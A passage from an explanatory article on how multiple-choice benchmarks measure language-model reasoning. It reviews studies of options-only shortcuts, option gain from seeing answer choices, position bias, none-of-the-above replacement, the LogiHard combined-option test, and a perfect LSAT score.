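Finally, the models had to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, they did about as well this way as when they picked an option directly. Giving them an unrelated question instead lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the questions they wrote contained useful information. In 43 cases on ARC where LLaMA-2 picked the correct answer and wrote a question that one of the options could answer, 42% of its questions matched the original.

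The reasoning models in the 2025 study appeared to use a similar mixture of strategies. In their written reasoning, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options and guessed what the question was. They also used shallow cues. For example, one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. On ARC, answers that relied on shallow cues were more likely to be wrong. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted whether an answer was right.

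The models usually guessed the question correctly when they chose the right answer and rarely when they didn't, but this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model guesses a question that fits a wrong option, that question can hardly be the original, so the match rate for wrong answers was bound to be low. A model that picks the right answer from a shallow cue can also produce a plausible question afterwards.

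Balepur and colleagues checked whether the written reasoning was informative. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked. The researchers also edited the options of 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct answer or making it false, and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the edit. These checks would catch reasoning unrelated to the answer, but they can't rule out a convincing explanation for a choice the model made in some other way.

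### How common are shortcuts?

*BenchMarker* estimates how often items can be answered for the wrong reasons. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks using only the answer options. The models also guessed the missing question, so that correct answers could be excluded when that guess was right.

This made a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The models could answer 83% of its items from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts. The share with shortcuts was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and 31% for HellaSwag. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample. The toolkit may miss some shortcuts because a model can pick the correct answer first and then invent a matching question. None of the 12 benchmarks was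 a logic exam.

Researchers disagree about whether the other successes are a problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats options-only success as a sign of a basic flaw in asking models to choose an answer instead of producing one. Balepur and colleagues reply that some of the strategies use the same skills as the test. For instance, a model needs to know some science to work out a science question from its options.

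That reply is more convincing for tests of knowledge than for tests of logic. The passage in a logic item supplies the premises, and the test-taker is supposed to work from them even if they are unusual. Reconstructing a typical argument about buses and complaints takes a lot of knowledge about how such arguments go, and the model may also reason well about the argument it reconstructed. But that doesn't show the model would account for any differences in the real passage.

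### Do models use the same cues when they can see the question?

The experiment with edited premises showed that a model that could rely on cues may still use the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to training a person on examples that contain giveaways. A person shown only the part with the giveaways has to learn them, but a person shown the whole example may still learn to do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat success on partial items as a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, not as proof that it does.

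Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options alone to answer multiple-choice questions. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different answers. For example, if the options were "the sun" and "the rain", the sun would be the answer to one question and the rain the answer to the other. A model that used only the options could do no better than chance across such pairs.

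The researchers ranked 12 models on the original datasets and again on 820 questions of this kind. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 and 0.91 depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. This means about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. A model that owed its high rank to cues in the options would have dropped. However, if all the models relied on cues to the same extent, their scores could have fallen together without changing the ranking. The models were also older and answered without extended reasoning.

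BenchMarker gave ten newer models the complete items, including the question. If the models used shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the items that contain them. In 11 of the 12 benchmarks, their average accuracy was no higher on those items than on the others. The exception was SuperGPQA, with 53% accuracy on items with shortcuts and 47% on the rest. Removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of the models. The accuracy comparison isn't conclusive, because items with shortcuts may be harder in other ways, which could hide the benefit of the shortcuts.

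The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When Balepur and colleagues added the questions back to the ARC items they had studied, the reasoning still involved recalling facts and eliminating options. It sometimes also included shallow cues, such as an answer being a "textbook example", but usually after the models had solved the problem.

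## How much do models gain from seeing the options while they reason?

In a study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Raman and colleagues asked 27 models the same questions with and without options. This comparison measures how much the options help a model that can also read the question, which options-only tests can't show. The models ranged from small ones such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B to OpenAI's o3, and the benchmarks included MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

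### When the model sees the options

Suppose a question asks which positive number makes x² + x equal 156, and the options are 10, 11, 12 and 13. In the free-text format, the model has to solve the equation. If it sees the options from the start, it can try each number until it finds that 12² + 12 = 156. Raman and colleagues also used a delayed format, in which the model works out its own answer, then sees the options and picks one.

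In the strictest version of the delayed format, the model had to pick an option without reasoning further. Most of the reasoning models couldn't do this and reasoned again after seeing the options. The exceptions were the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off.

### Correcting for guessing

Options raise a model's score even if it learns nothing from them, because it can guess. Raman and colleagues subtract the effect of guessing to get what this section calls the option gain, *E*. If *k* is the number of options, *A*<sub>MC</sub> the accuracy with options and *A*<sub>FT</sub> the accuracy in free text, then:

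*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub> × (*k* − 1)/*k*

For example, suppose a model gets 70% of four-option items right in free text. If it guessed at random on the other 30%, it would get a quarter of those right, for a total of 77.5%. If it gets 90% with the options, the option gain is 12.5 points.

The formula counts anything better than blind guessing as a gain. If the same model could rule out two distractors on every item it couldn't solve, it would get half of those items right and score 85%, a gain of 7.5 points. The gain can also be negative if distractors lead a model away from answers it would have found without seeing the options.

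### What the options add

Raman and colleagues calculated the gain on four-option questions whose free-text answers a program could check. Most of the leading open reasoning models gained more than any non-reasoning model did.

Models may gain from seeing the options because they can correct a small error by picking the nearest one, such as choosing 36 after calculating 35.8. For questions that a model got wrong in free text but right with options, the researchers checked how often the correct option was the one closest to the model's free-text answer. Across five reasoning models, the rate ranged from 21% to 31%, with a median of 23%. Even that may be mostly coincidence, since one of four options will be closest to an unrelated number about a quarter of the time. The rate was 86% for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model without extended reasoning, so rounding to the nearest option may explain much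 more of what weaker models gain.

The delayed format gives better evidence that the options help with the reasoning itself, because a model that sees the options late has the same chance of a lucky guess as one that sees them early. However, models in the delayed format often failed to match a correct answer to the right option. Qwen2.5 72B did this 40% of the time. Raman and colleagues therefore gave credit if the model was right either in free text or after seeing the options. Even so, the three largest non-reasoning models scored higher when they saw the options first. The difference was even larger for the Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched off in the second step.

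Seeing the options can help models catch some of their mistakes. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually began a multiple-choice question by trying to solve it as if there were no options. If their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or checked each option in turn.

Delaying the options doesn't prevent this if the model can reason again once it sees them. Reasoning models that got a second round of reasoning scored higher when the options were delayed than when they saw them first. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores are a good guide to free-text performance only when models finish reasoning before they see the options.

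### Does strict grading inflate the gain?

The option gain will look too large if graders reject correct free-text answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader that required an exact match with the reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, some of them paraphrases, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any response containing the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

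Faulty reference solutions have the same effect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Together, these flaws made the models look substantially worse than they were.

Raman and colleagues reduced the problem by using answers that were mostly numbers or formulas and by accepting formulas that were algebraically equal. Their published code would still mark 3.1416 wrong if the reference answer were 3.14, but rejected near misses like this can't explain most of the reasoning models' gain. An answer that close would nearly always be closer to the correct option than to any other, and the correct option was the closest in only about a quarter of these models' cases.

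*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several such explanations directly, using 670 four-option calculation problems in atmospheric science. In one format, models chose an option. In the other, they wrote a program to calculate the answer without seeing the options, and an answer within 5% of the reference counted as correct.

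Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Accepting any answer within 20% of the reference raised the score without options only to 61.9%, so strict tolerance explains very little of the difference. Faulty answer keys explain more of it, since the researchers judged 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems defective. Across six models, the gap after correcting for guessing was 20 to 39 points on all the problems and 12 to 27 points without the defective ones. Ran and colleagues apply this correction to the score with options instead of the free-text score, which makes their gaps a third larger than *E* would be for the same four-option items.

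Having to write a program could also have lowered the scores without options. But on the researchers' own benchmark, capable models' scores differed by only about three points between writing a program and answering in prose. The scoring also differed between the formats. Some problems ask for several quantities, and when options were given, choosing the correct letter earned full credit even if the model's program got one of the quantities wrong. Part of the gap therefore exists because the format without options required more of the models.

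Ran and colleagues read the responses and found that models often calculated the same wrong value in both formats and then picked the nearest option. Some responses included an explicit statement that the calculated value wasn't listed. The researchers don't give a count, so it's unclear whether this finding conflicts with the low figure for reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study.

### Answer matching

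A program can compare numbers, but many questions have answers in words. Chandak and colleagues grade these by answer matching. The model being tested answers without seeing the options. A second model then gets the question, the response and the reference answer, and checks whether the response means the same as the reference. The second model doesn't have to solve the question itself.

The researchers measured agreement between graders using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They started with MATH, a benchmark of math problems whose answers a program can check reliably. Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, reached 0.97 when matching responses to the reference answer, and the much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98. DeepSeek V3 reached only 0.72 when it had to judge responses without the reference answer.

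Grading the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, by multiple choice gave a π of only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit for a problem it had failed in free text. Lucky guesses alone wouldn't make π this low. The model solved about 52% of the problems in free text, so if it had chosen the right option on all of those and guessed at random among four options on the rest, π would have been about 0.75.

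People graded 800 free-form responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best automated answer matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

Many multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for answer matching because they are too vague without their options or have several correct answers. Removing these cut the datasets by more than half, and the remaining questions leaned toward science and math. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers in one response.

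### How large is the gain?

On the GPQA Diamond questions that remained after this filtering, scores fell by more than 20% without options, and the best model got 60%. The loss of lucky guesses can account for most of a raw drop like this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a comparison of 11 newer models on GPQA Diamond, with a panel of models grading the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell by 15 points without options, but the option gain was only about 3 points.

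*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used 850 pairs of news questions, each asked with five options and in free text. Raw accuracy was about 16 points lower in free text, and the option gain was 10 to 11 points. The six chatbots ranked the same in both formats, whereas Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank.

The table shows Raman and colleagues' formula applied to these results and to those of three models from the atmospheric science study, using the 20% tolerance and all 670 problems.

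| Questions and models | Options per item | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Option gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 4 | 66 | 51 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond, best score | 4 | 91 | 77 | 8 |
| News, six chatbots | 5 | 86.9 | 70.2–71.1 | 10–11 |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 4 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 15 |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 94.5 | 61.9 | 23 |
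| Atmospheric science, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 88.1 | 45.8 | 29 |

The gain varies so much between kinds of question that a figure for one kind can't reliably predict the gain on another. Gains may be large on long calculations because models have many chances to make a mistake that the options can reveal, though the defective answer keys also inflate the gains in the last three rows.

### Do stronger models gain more?

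Raman and colleagues found the largest gains among reasoning models. The atmospheric science results only partly match this pattern. The two models that used extended reasoning gained more than three of the four that didn't, but the fourth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gained the most of all six.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found the opposite pattern with a method they call answer pooling. They combine the options from several questions about the same passage into one list, and the model has to match each question to its answer. Five four-option questions, for example, give a list of 20. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it, but one that was picking the least implausible of four options now has 16 more to rule out, many of them about the same passage.

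On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, pooling lowered the score of the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 95.5% to 92.3%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. Part of each drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since random guessing gets 25% of the items right without pooling and 5% with it. Corrected for guessing, the drops are about 2 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 17 for Qwen2.5 7B.

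A longer list might be harder for reasons unrelated to elimination. To check, the researchers replaced the distractors with correct answers to questions about other passages, keeping the list the same length. Every text model then scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had on the ordinary multiple-choice version, so the plausible distractors caused the losses.

These results may be consistent with those of Raman and colleagues. Eltahir and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so they couldn't test whether reasoning makes models better at using the options. The pooled list also still contains the correct answer, so a strong model can check candidates against the passage, which it can't do without options. Strong models may benefit from seeing the right answer even if they seldom need to eliminate implausible options.

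### Is checking candidates a fault?

Option gain includes gains from both shallow cues and sound checking, so a large gain doesn't prove cheating. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) decide whether checking candidates counts as a shortcut by asking whether it replaces the step the problem is meant to test and whether it establishes that the answer is right.

Trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if that method is accepted and the solver covers every possibility. Recalling a plausible answer and checking that it fits one condition is not legitimate, because other answers might fit too. Ren and colleagues explicitly allow solvers to eliminate listed options, so by their rule, trying the options 10, 11, 12 and 13 in x² + x = 156 is fair on a multiple-choice test. Trying numbers until one works would be a shortcut on a free-text question meant to test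 whether a model can derive the roots.

The rule leaves room for disagreement. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and tested primes near that value until six consecutive ones gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaced the intended number theory. But the matching product proves that the answer is correct, because a whole number has only one prime factorization.

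The example also shows that a model can produce its own candidate answers without being given any. Ren and colleagues used an automatic judge to detect shortcuts in models' solutions. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at the level of math and science olympiads, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. The judge matched expert labels on about three-quarters of a sample and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified. These figures are rough, but they suggest that free-text scores also partly reflect shortcuts rather than derivation.

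### Would logic exams show the same gain?

None of the 15 benchmarks in Raman and colleagues' study is a logic exam. For MMLU, they also filtered out questions with the kind of wording that logic exams use most, such as "which of the following" and "what can be concluded from the passage", because these questions usually can't be answered without their options. The filter would have removed the bus question, whose stem begins "Which one of the following".

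Asking the bus question in free text would make it harder to grade. Option D, that growing patience doesn't explain the whole fall in complaints, is only one of the argument's assumptions. Two others are that a fall in the number of passengers doesn't explain it and that the bus company hasn't made it harder to complain. A model that named either of these would be right, but a matcher with only option D as its reference would mark it wrong. The free-text score would then be too low, and the measured gain from seeing the options too high. A fair test would need a list of acceptable answers or a grader that could judge new ones.

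The delayed format would solve only part of the problem. A model could write down an assumption before seeing the options, but if that assumption were about passenger numbers, the model would still have to work out whether the argument depends on D. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do this, because the task on this kind of item is to judge proposed statements against a passage. People who take the LSAT also see the options, so a model's multiple-choice score is the right one to compare with theirs.

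Puzzles with a single answer are easier to ask both with and without options. ZebraLogic has a multiple-choice version and a full-grid version, and *Town Hall Debate Prompting* (2025) used both to test a method in which a model plays several characters who debate the answer. The paper wasn't designed to measure option gain, and comparing its two sets of scores wouldn't measure it, because filling in a whole grid takes more work than answering one question about it.

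The studies in the table cover science, calculation and news, so they don't measure how much models gain from the options on the LSAT. As an illustration, suppose a model gets 98% on five-option LSAT items. If the options helped it as much as they did on the news questions, it would get about 84% without them. If they helped it as much as they helped DeepSeek V4 Flash on atmospheric science, it would get about 61%.

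## What happens to scores when options are reordered, removed or combined?

Removing all the options turns a multiple-choice question into a different task, but researchers can also keep the format and change only the options. Reordering them doesn't change the logic, so it shouldn't affect a model that reasons. Replacing the correct option with "no other option is correct" requires the model to reject all the others. Combining options into new ones, such as "I or II", adds a step of logic.

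### Reordering the options

Option D in the bus question would still be correct if it came first. A model has a position bias if it favours options because of their place in the list or the letter beside them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, the model chose A when A was heat, but also when A was light, solar or electrical. A test that used only the first order would have given it full credit.

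Ok and colleagues summarise two explanations that researchers offered for this bias in 2023. Zheng and colleagues traced it mainly to a general preference for certain letters. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that position matters most when a model is uncertain between its leading choices.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Logical Reasoning Tasks* (Bao, Gendron and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on ReClor, LogiQA and its later version, LogiQAv2. The table shows the models' scores on the original questions, with the options shuffled, and with the correct option replaced.

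| Benchmark | Model | Original (%) | Shuffled (%) | Correct option replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 19.2 |
| ReClor | GPT-4 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 14.5 |
| LogiQA | GPT-3.5 | 37.6 | 39.5 | 24.5 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 10.1 |
| LogiQAv2 | GPT-3.5 | 50.9 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| LogiQAv2 | GPT-4 | 52.3 | 26.2 | 17.3 |

Shuffling the options had little effect on ReClor and raised GPT-4's score on LogiQA, but it halved both models' scores on LogiQAv2. Bao and colleagues thought the models might have seen ReClor and LogiQA in training, but not the later LogiQAv2. Memorized answer positions can't explain this pattern, because shuffling would then have lowered scores on the benchmarks the models had seen. The prompts also differed, since the shuffled version included a worked example. On the shuffled LogiQAv2, both models scored close to the 25% expected from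 guessing, which a mistake in preparing the shuffled questions would also produce.

Accurate models have less room for position bias. Ok and colleagues gave 41 open models each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appeared once beside each letter. A question "flips" if the model's choice changes between rotations. Across 12 benchmarks, including LogiQA, the share of questions that flipped fell almost in step with rising accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.95). Part of this is arithmetic. A model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one rotation, so if *A* is its average accuracy over all rotations and *k* is the number of options:

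flip rate ≤ *k* × (1 − *A*)

A model with 98% accuracy on five-option questions can therefore change its answer on at most 10% of them. The relationship also held where this limit had no effect. In the main experiments, the models gave a letter without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

Counting how often a model picks each letter doesn't reveal how many of its answers depend on the order. A question that never flips adds one choice to every letter, so only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. With unevenness measured as the standard deviation of the letters' shares, Ok and colleagues showed that:

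unevenness over all questions = flip rate × unevenness over the flipping questions

A model that flips on 10% of questions with a strong preference for some letters (0.20) would have the same overall unevenness (0.02) as one that flips on 40% with a weak preference (0.05).

Before any correction, moving all the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 points. Adjusting for each model's letter preferences cut that gain to 9.6 points, but about as many questions flipped as before. Combining the model's answers to each order and its reverse cut it to 8.2 points and also made flips rarer. This second method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which models consistently chose the same wrong option rose by 6.2 points.

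A model can also give stable answers by using a shortcut. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, gave three models only the options from 400 questions and placed the correct option in each of four positions. The models' average scores stayed within 2.2 points of their scores in the original order. The models were responding to the content of the options, which shuffling doesn't change. For example, option D in the bus question is the most cautious option wherever it appears.

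Reasoning models' scores can also change when options are reordered. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reported that their scores on GPQA Diamond mostly moved by more than five points when the order of the options or the position of the correct one changed. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so five points is about ten questions, and some of the movement may be chance. Ku checked for the same bias on the LSAT by giving every model the same shuffled copy.

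### Removing the correct option

When D is an option, a test-taker can solve the bus question by comparing the options and choosing the best one. That method fails under none-of-the-above replacement, which puts "no other option is correct" in D's place. The test-taker then has to establish that the argument doesn't depend on A, B, C or E. The replacement also removes the cautious wording that pointed to D and any text the test-taker remembered.

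The change doesn't suit every question. The bus question has a definite standard, because the argument either depends on an assumption or it doesn't. Many exam questions instead ask which option would *most* weaken an argument. If the best option is removed, a model that picks one that weakens the argument slightly hasn't clearly made a mistake.

Bao and colleagues worded the new option "none of the other options are correct" and told the models they could choose it. GPT-4's score on ReClor still fell from 87.4% to 14.5%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-4 was favouring the distractors. It did worse than GPT-3.5 on all three benchmarks. On a version of ReClor with both changes, asking for a chain of thought raised GPT-4's score only from 13.1% to 18.2%.

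The researchers also tested models trained to score each option separately. One of these, AMR-LE, was trained on all three benchmarks and scored 97.0% on ReClor before the replacement and 29.0% after it. This drop shows little about its reasoning, because AMR-LE processes the passage, the stem and a single option at a time, without information about whether the other options are correct.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 from a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. All 16 models they tested lost accuracy on both. The table shows results for six of them on the English version of MMLU. The last column gives the loss calculated from scores corrected for guessing, using the same correction as in the options-only tests.

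| Model | Original (%) | Correct option replaced (%) | Share of score lost (%) | Share lost, corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 17 | 26 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 27 | 38 |
| Llama-2 7B | 40 | 29 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 31 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 86 | Over 100 |

Across the models and both sets of questions, scores fell by 10% to 93% of their original value. Measuring losses this way can make a weak model look robust. Llama-2 lost about the same share as o3-mini, mainly because its score started close to chance.

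DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, kept the largest share of their scores. The researchers didn't ask the other models for a chain of thought. Rejecting three options without writing anything down may be much harder than recognising a correct one, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning models' chance to work through the options. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts might change the results.

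Sánchez Salido and colleagues also used the losses to look for memorization. The average loss was larger on the public MMLU questions (57%) than on the private ones (50%), as they would expect if the models had memorized parts of MMLU. But the models lost slightly more on a Spanish translation of MMLU than on the English original, although they were more likely to have memorized the English text. In their summary of the journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers describe the differences between languages as minimal.

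### Poor reasoning or reluctance?

A model may fail after the replacement because it can't reject the distractors, or because it has learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the second reason helps explain the scores below chance. Avoiding an option because it is rarely right would be a shortcut, but it wouldn't show that the model had recalled the original answers.

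Their design can't separate the two causes, because the replacement was correct on every question. A program that always chose it would score 100%. Bao and colleagues also trained Alpaca 7B, a small open model, on LogiQA. After they made both changes to half of the training questions, its score on questions with the replacement rose from 28.4% to 67.3%, while its score on the original questions fell from 11.1% to 4.3%. The model had probably learned to pick the new option, since better reasoning should have helped on both kinds of question.

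The wording of the option also affects scores. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered grade-school math questions with five options, the last of which was always correct. It scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above", although both versions require the same math.

A better test includes the option in every question but makes it correct in only some of them. The tester can then compare how often the model chooses it when it is correct and when it is not.

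| Model's behaviour | Chooses the option when it is correct | Chooses the option when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects distractors reliably | Often | Rarely |
| Can't tell whether any listed option is correct | At some rate | At about the same rate |
| Avoids the option | Rarely | Almost never |

Raman and colleagues used this design in their delayed format. Replacing the correct answer lowered performance by 2 to 15 points. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "no other option is correct" on 58% of the questions where that option was correct and on about 6% of those where it was wrong. This shows that the model was responding to whether the right answer was listed.

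DeepSeek R1 70B still missed the option on 42% of the questions where that option was correct. The model may tend to avoid the option, which could explain some of these misses. On others, it may have worked out a wrong answer that was listed. Its earlier free-text answers could help separate these cases. If the model first found the right value and then chose a distractor, the error came from how it used the options, not from its original solution.

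People also have trouble with "none of the above" as an option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) used it both as the correct answer and as a distractor, and reported parallels between people and models.

### Do newer models still lose points?

By 2026, shuffling and replacement seemed to lower strong models' scores very little. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 6,235 exam questions. No model lost more than 1.7 points from shuffling or 1.9 points from replacement, and some scores rose slightly.

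The original scores behind these differences may not be reliable. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 79.06%, the same score that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two papers have the same lead author and use collections of the same size. Both also report 81.41% for DeepSeek-R1, but that could be a legitimate reuse of an earlier result for the same model. The other ten scores are all multiples of half a point. Unrounded results on 6,235 questions would almost never all be such multiples, so the researchers may have rounded them or used a smaller sample.

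If the original scores are wrong, so are the calculated losses, but the scores after replacement (77% to 82%) don't depend on the original scores. If the scores after replacement are accurate, the models chose the replacement on most questions, unlike GPT-4 in 2023. The test may also have been easier than Bao's, because most questions in the 2025 collection had three options, which left only two to reject.

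### Combining the options

In May 2026, Liu, Weng and colleagues introduced LogiHard to test models with a harder change. It turns the four options of an ordinary question into statements I to IV, then builds new options from them using "only", "or", "not" and "neither". The model has to select every new option that is true.

The bus question could become a LogiHard question after dropping one distractor and moving the correct option to II:

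> Which of the following is an assumption on which the argument depends?
>
> I. Every rider who is delayed by a late bus complains to the company.
> II. The fall in complaints is not due entirely to riders growing more patient with late buses.
> III. The times on the electronic displays are always accurate.
> IV. Punctuality is the only thing that riders value in a bus service.
>
> Select all that are correct.
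>
> A. I or II
> B. Only III
> C. Not III
> D. III or IV
> E. Neither I nor IV
> F. Not II

In the new options, "II" is short for "II is an assumption on which the argument depends". Only II is such an assumption. A is true because an "or" statement needs only one true part. C and E are true because they deny that the other statements are assumptions. B, D and F are false. The full answer is A, C and E, and a model that selects only A and C gets no credit.

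The short forms can be misread. Someone might take "not III" to mean that the displays are sometimes inaccurate. The argument doesn't depend on that either, so C would be wrong on that reading.

The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, and kept the 2,000 that ranked hardest. They converted 539 questions that had four options and a single answer, and left the other 1,461 in their ordinary form. The table shows results for five of the models and for 30 graduate-level volunteers.

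| Test-taker | Ordinary questions (%) | Combined questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 69.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 51.7 | 5.0 |
| Human volunteers | 84.0 | 79.5 |

Many failures came from incomplete answers. According to Liu and colleagues, 58.3% of responses to combined questions stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though the model had identified others in its reasoning. In one puzzle about which days five cars are allowed on the road, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly worked out that today was Thursday, which made statement I true and the other three false. It wrote that "only I", "not III" and "not IV" were all true, but answered with just "only I".

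Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards models for finding a single correct answer. They didn't test this by training a model on questions with several answers. If this explanation is right, these models have adapted to an answer format in how they report their conclusions, but not in how they reach them.

### What does LogiHard measure?

Knowing the original answer settles the truth of all four statements. Someone who remembers that the option about patience is correct knows that II is true and that I, III and IV are false, and can mark all six new options without reading about the buses. The researchers argue that LogiHard defeats memorization because a model that remembers only the original answer could do no better than guess. This assumes that the model doesn't know how the new options relate to the old ones, but the question itself makes the relationship fairly clear.

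A model that had memorized the original questions and could apply "or" and "not" would pass LogiHard, so a high score could still come from recall, and a low score isn't evidence of memorization. The failures point to trouble with combining and selecting. Of the 408 failures the researchers examined, 21% contained errors in judging the original statements and 90% contained errors in moving from those statements to the new options, with some containing both.

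Failing to select every true option can't fully explain the low scores. Models were right on 12.4% of the questions with two or more true options, and even with just one true option, they were right on only 31.2%. A model that got one of these single-option questions wrong must have chosen a false option, either alone or alongside the true one, or given no usable answer.

Some of the "errors" may also come from the answer key. In one question, a scholar notes that ethnic groups that avoid smoking and drinking live five to ten years less than groups that don't, and concludes that these habits may not affect lifespan. The task is to identify what most effectively challenges the argument. According to statement II, the abstaining groups have a monotonous, very high-calorie diet. According to statement III, smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers.

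Claude Opus 4.6 judged that statements III and IV both challenge the scholar, so it rejected the option "not III and not IV". The answer key marks that option as correct because II was the best answer to the original question. Yet the researchers' commentary describes Claude's judgment of the statements as correct. If III challenges the argument, Claude was right to reject the option. The conversion treats every option except the original answer as false, which doesn't work when the question asks for the best of several reasonable options.

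### How large is the drop?

The two columns of model scores don't show results for the same questions in two forms. The conversion works only on questions with exactly four options, so the ordinary questions probably differ from the converted ones in type as well as form. Software also chose each question based on the model's answers so far (an adaptive test), so two models, or one model in two conditions, could face questions of different difficulty.

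The samples were also small. The test used at most 60 questions per condition, and GLM-5's scores are consistent with 23 correct answers out of 33 ordinary questions and 23 out of 60 combined ones. Its 31-point drop has a margin of error of about 20 points, even before allowing for differences between the questions. But all 12 models did worse on combined questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

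Exact scoring also makes the combined questions harder to get right by luck. Six options allow 63 different answers, so a random guess succeeds less than 2% of the time, compared with a third of the time on an ordinary three-option question. If GLM-5's ordinary questions all had three options, correcting for guessing would lower its score from 69.7% to about 55%. If they all had five, it would be about 62%. The lower chance of guessing correctly would then account for roughly 8 to 15 points of its drop.

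Small error rates also compound when a model has to judge every option correctly. If a model judged each of six options correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole set right only about 38% of the time (0.85<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.38), which is close to GLM-5's score. The volunteers' 79.5% would correspond to about 96% per option. People would still be clearly ahead, but by much less than the gap between 38% and 80% suggests. Scoring each option separately would show how close the models came.

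The comparison with people also has a problem, because the volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats. Anyone who saw the ordinary version first could have reused that work on the combined version, an advantage the models didn't have.

A fairer experiment would give people and models the same questions in both formats, show each version to different people, and give credit for each option judged correctly. In a third condition, the tester could reveal the original answer, for example by stating that only II is correct, and ask for all the true combinations. A model that still failed would be struggling with the combinations or the instruction to select them all. If it passed, its difficulty would be in reasoning about the passage.

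## Do perfect LSAT scores show reasoning?

In April 2026, Ku reported the first perfect score by a language model on a published LSAT. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 items correctly. Ku attributes the result to reasoning, partly because two other models did worse without it.

### Earlier scores

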